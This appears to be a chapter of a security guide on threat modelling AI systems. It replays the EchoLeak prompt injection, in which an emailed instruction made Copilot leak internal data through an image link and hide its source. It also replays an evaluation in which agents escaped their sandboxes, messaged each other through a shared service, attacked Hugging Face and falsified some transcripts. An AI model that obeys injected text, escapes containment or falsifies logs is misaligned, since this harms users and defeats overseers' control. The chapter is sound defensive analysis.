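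EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, followed the instructions, and put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

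| Flow | Guard | Why the guard failed | What would have flagged the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email → prompt | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient | Attack tests that adapt to the classifier |
| Internal files → same prompt | None reported | Copilot could read whatever the employee could read | Labels, since the prompt becomes {U, S} |
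| Model → displayed answer | A filter that removes outside links | It recognised only some ways of writing a link | A contract that lists "the filter recognises every link" as an assumption |
| Displayed answer → browser → outside server | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A permitted Microsoft service could pass requests on to other sites | A diagram that shows the browser and each permitted service |

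Labels alone would not have stopped the leak, because the employee was entitled to read the internal files and a label policy would have let Copilot display the answer. The policy would have blocked the leak only if the analyst had treated loading an image as a separate flow to the outside. State exploration has the same limit. The any-output assumption is more helpful here, because an analyst who accepts that the model may write any text has to ask what the browser will do with that text. This is the problem of improper output handling, which all three methods missed in the 2026 industrial comparison.

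Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, stresses that only employees could open Copilot, so an analyst who started from the list of permitted users would have found no outside attacker. A customer could have predicted the leak, but Ravia also stresses that no administrator's setting could have prevented it, as far as Aim Labs knew.

A threat model written in 2024 could reasonably have included EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's post, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. It was new in requiring no click, but it relied on the lethal trifecta, which was already familiar.

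A replay should also test the proposed fixes. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to follow commands inside them, which they think could have blocked EchoLeak. This might have blocked the original email, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat a similar defence, so the replay should include reworded versions of the email. Reddy and Gujral also propose basing access on where text came from, which is a stronger defence because ordinary code can enforce it.

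In the email, the attacker also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw no sign of where the instructions came from. In STRIDE, this is repudiation. The list of sources beside an answer should come from the code that retrieved them, never from the model.

### Replaying the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to measure how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

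The failed assumption was that a shared internal service would only supply the agents with software packages. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but used the same service, and METR notes that its makers hadn't designed it to keep users apart. The service could also reach the internet. The agents' isolation from each other and from the internet therefore depended on a component that OpenAI had installed for another purpose.

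Several methods would have exposed the connection between agents, even to someone who knew of no flaw in the software. A diagram with arrows running both ways between each of two agents and one service shows a path between the agents. Noninterference between agents means that nothing one agent does can change what another sees, and a shared service that retains traces of its users violates this. A model checker given two agents and one such service would find a two-step sequence in which one agent leaves a message and the other reads it.

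OpenAI's technical report lists the risks that its network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. Messages between agents are not on the list, so the replay suggests that the threat model omitted them. OpenAI had considered the route to the internet, but the agents got past the controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws. An analyst could not have named those flaws in advance, but could have asked what would still contain the agents if the package service was compromised.

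The threat model also went uncorrected after the evidence had contradicted it:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the service for other agents.
- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. On-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
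- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, the evaluations resumed. The agents were communicating again by the next day.

OpenAI's responders had repaired particular routes but left the assumption in place. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. An observation that contradicts an assumption has to reach the person responsible for it, who needs the authority to stop the system. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

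A threat model of OpenAI's public products would not have described this evaluation, which ran without the monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. Each configuration that runs with different safeguards needs its own analysis, even if no customer uses it.

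OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. An analyst who assumes that the component could produce any output doesn't have to decide which account is right.

METR and OpenAI also differ about the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs used by its graders and monitors. METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier training incidents, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the May warnings. A company that wants to replay its own incidents should store logs where the component can't write to them. It should also keep what METR asks for, which according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges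 independent root cause investigations* includes complete transcripts, the environments, and the ability to run the models again.

### Changes that call for a review

Most threat models go out of date less dramatically. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) review 60 studies of shortcuts and neglected maintenance in AI systems in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that model updates, changing data, feedback loops and growing autonomy open gaps in a system's protection over time. A yearly review would miss many of these changes, so the company should tie each review to an event that a person or monitoring tool will detect.

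| Change | What it can invalidate in the support assistant | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every measured attack rate, but not a proof that allows any output | The model file's fingerprint or the supplier's version name changes |
| New tool | The claim that every call passes through the validator | The executor's list of tools changes |
| New data source | The labels, and the list of people who can put text in the prompt | An engineer adds an input to prompt assembly |
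| Memory | The assumption that each email starts with no records in the prompt | Any data survives after a ticket closes |
| New supplier or host | The rule about where record data may go, and the reasons for trusting the weights | Purchasing staff start or change a contract |
| Changed setting or safeguard | Any result that depended on the old setting | Somebody edits the configuration |
| New use of the output | The list of what a false reply can cause | Another program requests access to replies or logs |
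| Contrary evidence | The assumption it contradicts | An alert, a failed test, or a published attack on a similar product |

The review can be small if the analyst has recorded what each result depends on. A new model version, for example, requires repeating only the attack tests. Adding memory is more disruptive because the formal model of the assistant covers one email and starts with an empty prompt. A record saved from Ms Okafor's ticket could reach the next customer in a way the search did not cover.

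Small changes can also combine to create a security gap. OpenAI's technical report warns that gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, and recommends having AI agents continuously attack a system's key security properties. This can catch a regression that no single trigger would reveal, but only in properties that somebody has written down.

### Threat models as files and inventories of parts

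A drawing in a slide deck can't set off any of these triggers. Some teams therefore keep the threat model as a structured text file beside the code. The open-source tools pytm and Threagile, for example, take a system described in Python or YAML and generate a diagram and a list of possible threats. An entry for the support assistant's outgoing email might contain these fields:

```
flow: tool executor -> send-email tool -> recipient
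boundary: company, outward
carries: record data
assumes: reply address comes from the database
enforced_by: validator.allow
test: test_forged_reply_to
owner: engineering team
review_on: [new tool, new mail software]
```

Whenever the code changes, a program can check that every crossing has a mechanism and a passing test, and that the tools in the file match the tools the executor accepts. It can also rerun traces from the model checker against the real software and search for risky patterns, such as two supposedly isolated parts that share a service.

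No such program can detect a flow that is missing from both the file and the code it inspects, or determine whether a test is demanding enough. A pattern search would have flagged OpenAI's package service only if somebody had recorded that agents could leave information in it.

An AI bill of materials lists the parts that went into the component. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* defines the machine-learning version as a catalogue of models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. For the support assistant, it would include the exact model file, its supplier and any compression applied to the model. The company should add the fixed instructions and tool descriptions, because a change to either can alter the model's behaviour.

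Software can compare this inventory with the running system. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, shows whether the company is running the file that the supplier published, but not whether that file contains a backdoor. The entry for training data is usually just the supplier's statement, and a program can confirm only that the entry exists. If the supplier hosts the model, the company has no file to hash and has to rely on a version name.

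### What official texts ask for

The main UK text is the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government submitted it to the European standards body ETSI, which developed it into *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

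| Subject | Wording in the ETSI standard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems" | The method |
| Regular review | Threat modelling "should include regular reviews and updates" | How often |
| Changed settings | It "shall" address risks arising "when a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated" | How thorough the new analysis must be |
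| Inventory | Organisations "shall maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including connections between them | The format |
| Permissions | Operators and developers "shall ensure" that an AI system's permissions are "only provided as required for functionality" | How to decide what is required |
| Major updates | Developers "should" treat them as new model versions and test again | What counts as major |

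The provisions on connections and permissions require an analyst to look beyond the model. The provision on threat modelling is weaker than it seems, because its only examples of AI-specific attacks are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data. Prompt injection, the support assistant's main threat, appears in the standard's introduction but not among these examples, so a company could cover every example and still miss it.

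Sotiropoulos's guide to the UK code is more demanding. Before an organisation gives an AI system access to other systems, its risk assessment should cover "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones", which comes close to the any-output assumption. The guide also tells chatbot developers to examine what happens if the system uses its integrations in the wrong order, a question suited to state exploration. But these are examples, and organisations may meet the code in other ways.

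NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, the successor to the 2022 version, contains the clearest recommendation to analyse the whole system. It advises developers to assess attacks and model failures "across the entire system", and to consider how they would notice a sudden rise in errors without relying on the model to report it. The NCSC states that this guidance is neither a checklist nor a full assurance framework. It also doesn't specifically cover reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents first left each other messages.

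According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the NCSC's 2026 paper defines seven classes of attack and links them to eight goals an attacker might have. The classes range from manipulating a model's inputs to attacking the hardware it runs on. An analyst can use them to check a threat model for omissions, but they cover attacks on the AI model, so they won't reveal a missing check in the executor.

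In August 2025, the US agency NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems, which adapt controls from its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of use. The proposal included both single agents and groups of agents. Reddy and Gujral map EchoLeak to controls from the same catalogue, including least privilege and information-flow enforcement. A company can use such a list to identify which protections it should have, but it still needs a system diagram to find every place where they belong.

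Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures must suit the circumstances and risks. The article lists types of attack, such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but doesn't specify a method of analysis. The support assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act. For high-risk systems, the cybersecurity requirement concerns unauthorised third parties, so an analyst has to cover mix-ups between customers under the article's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

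### A reviewer's checklist

| What to check | Evidence that would satisfy the reviewer |
|---|---|
| The diagram matches the running system | A list of prompt inputs and tools generated from the deployed code, with every difference explained |
| Isolated parts really are isolated | A list of every service that two of them can reach, and a test in which one tries to signal to the other |
| Every boundary has a mechanism | The location of the code, and a test that fails when an engineer switches the mechanism off |
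| The behavioural assumption suits each harm | A written reason, plus a complete list of ways out wherever a proof allows any output |
| Exceptions to the label policy are deliberate | An owner, a reason and an expiry date for each |
| A clean model-checking result means something | The bounds of the search, a trace of the system doing useful work, and a false claim that the checker rejected |
| Contract assumptions hold | An alarm from a deliberate violation, or a dated check by a named owner |
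| Attack rates apply to this system | Counts, intervals, the testers' budget, the exact version tested, and results from attackers who adapted |
| The ranking of defences is stable | The source of each input, and how wrong it would have to be to change the order |
| The model predicts known incidents | A dated replay of EchoLeak and at least one other incident, including the steps the model missed |
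| Reviews happen when they should | The last change to a model or tool, and the review that it triggered |
| Warnings reach somebody who can act | A record of a real or practice alert, showing who received it and who could have stopped the system |
| Logs are reliable | A test in which the component tries and fails to alter its own record |
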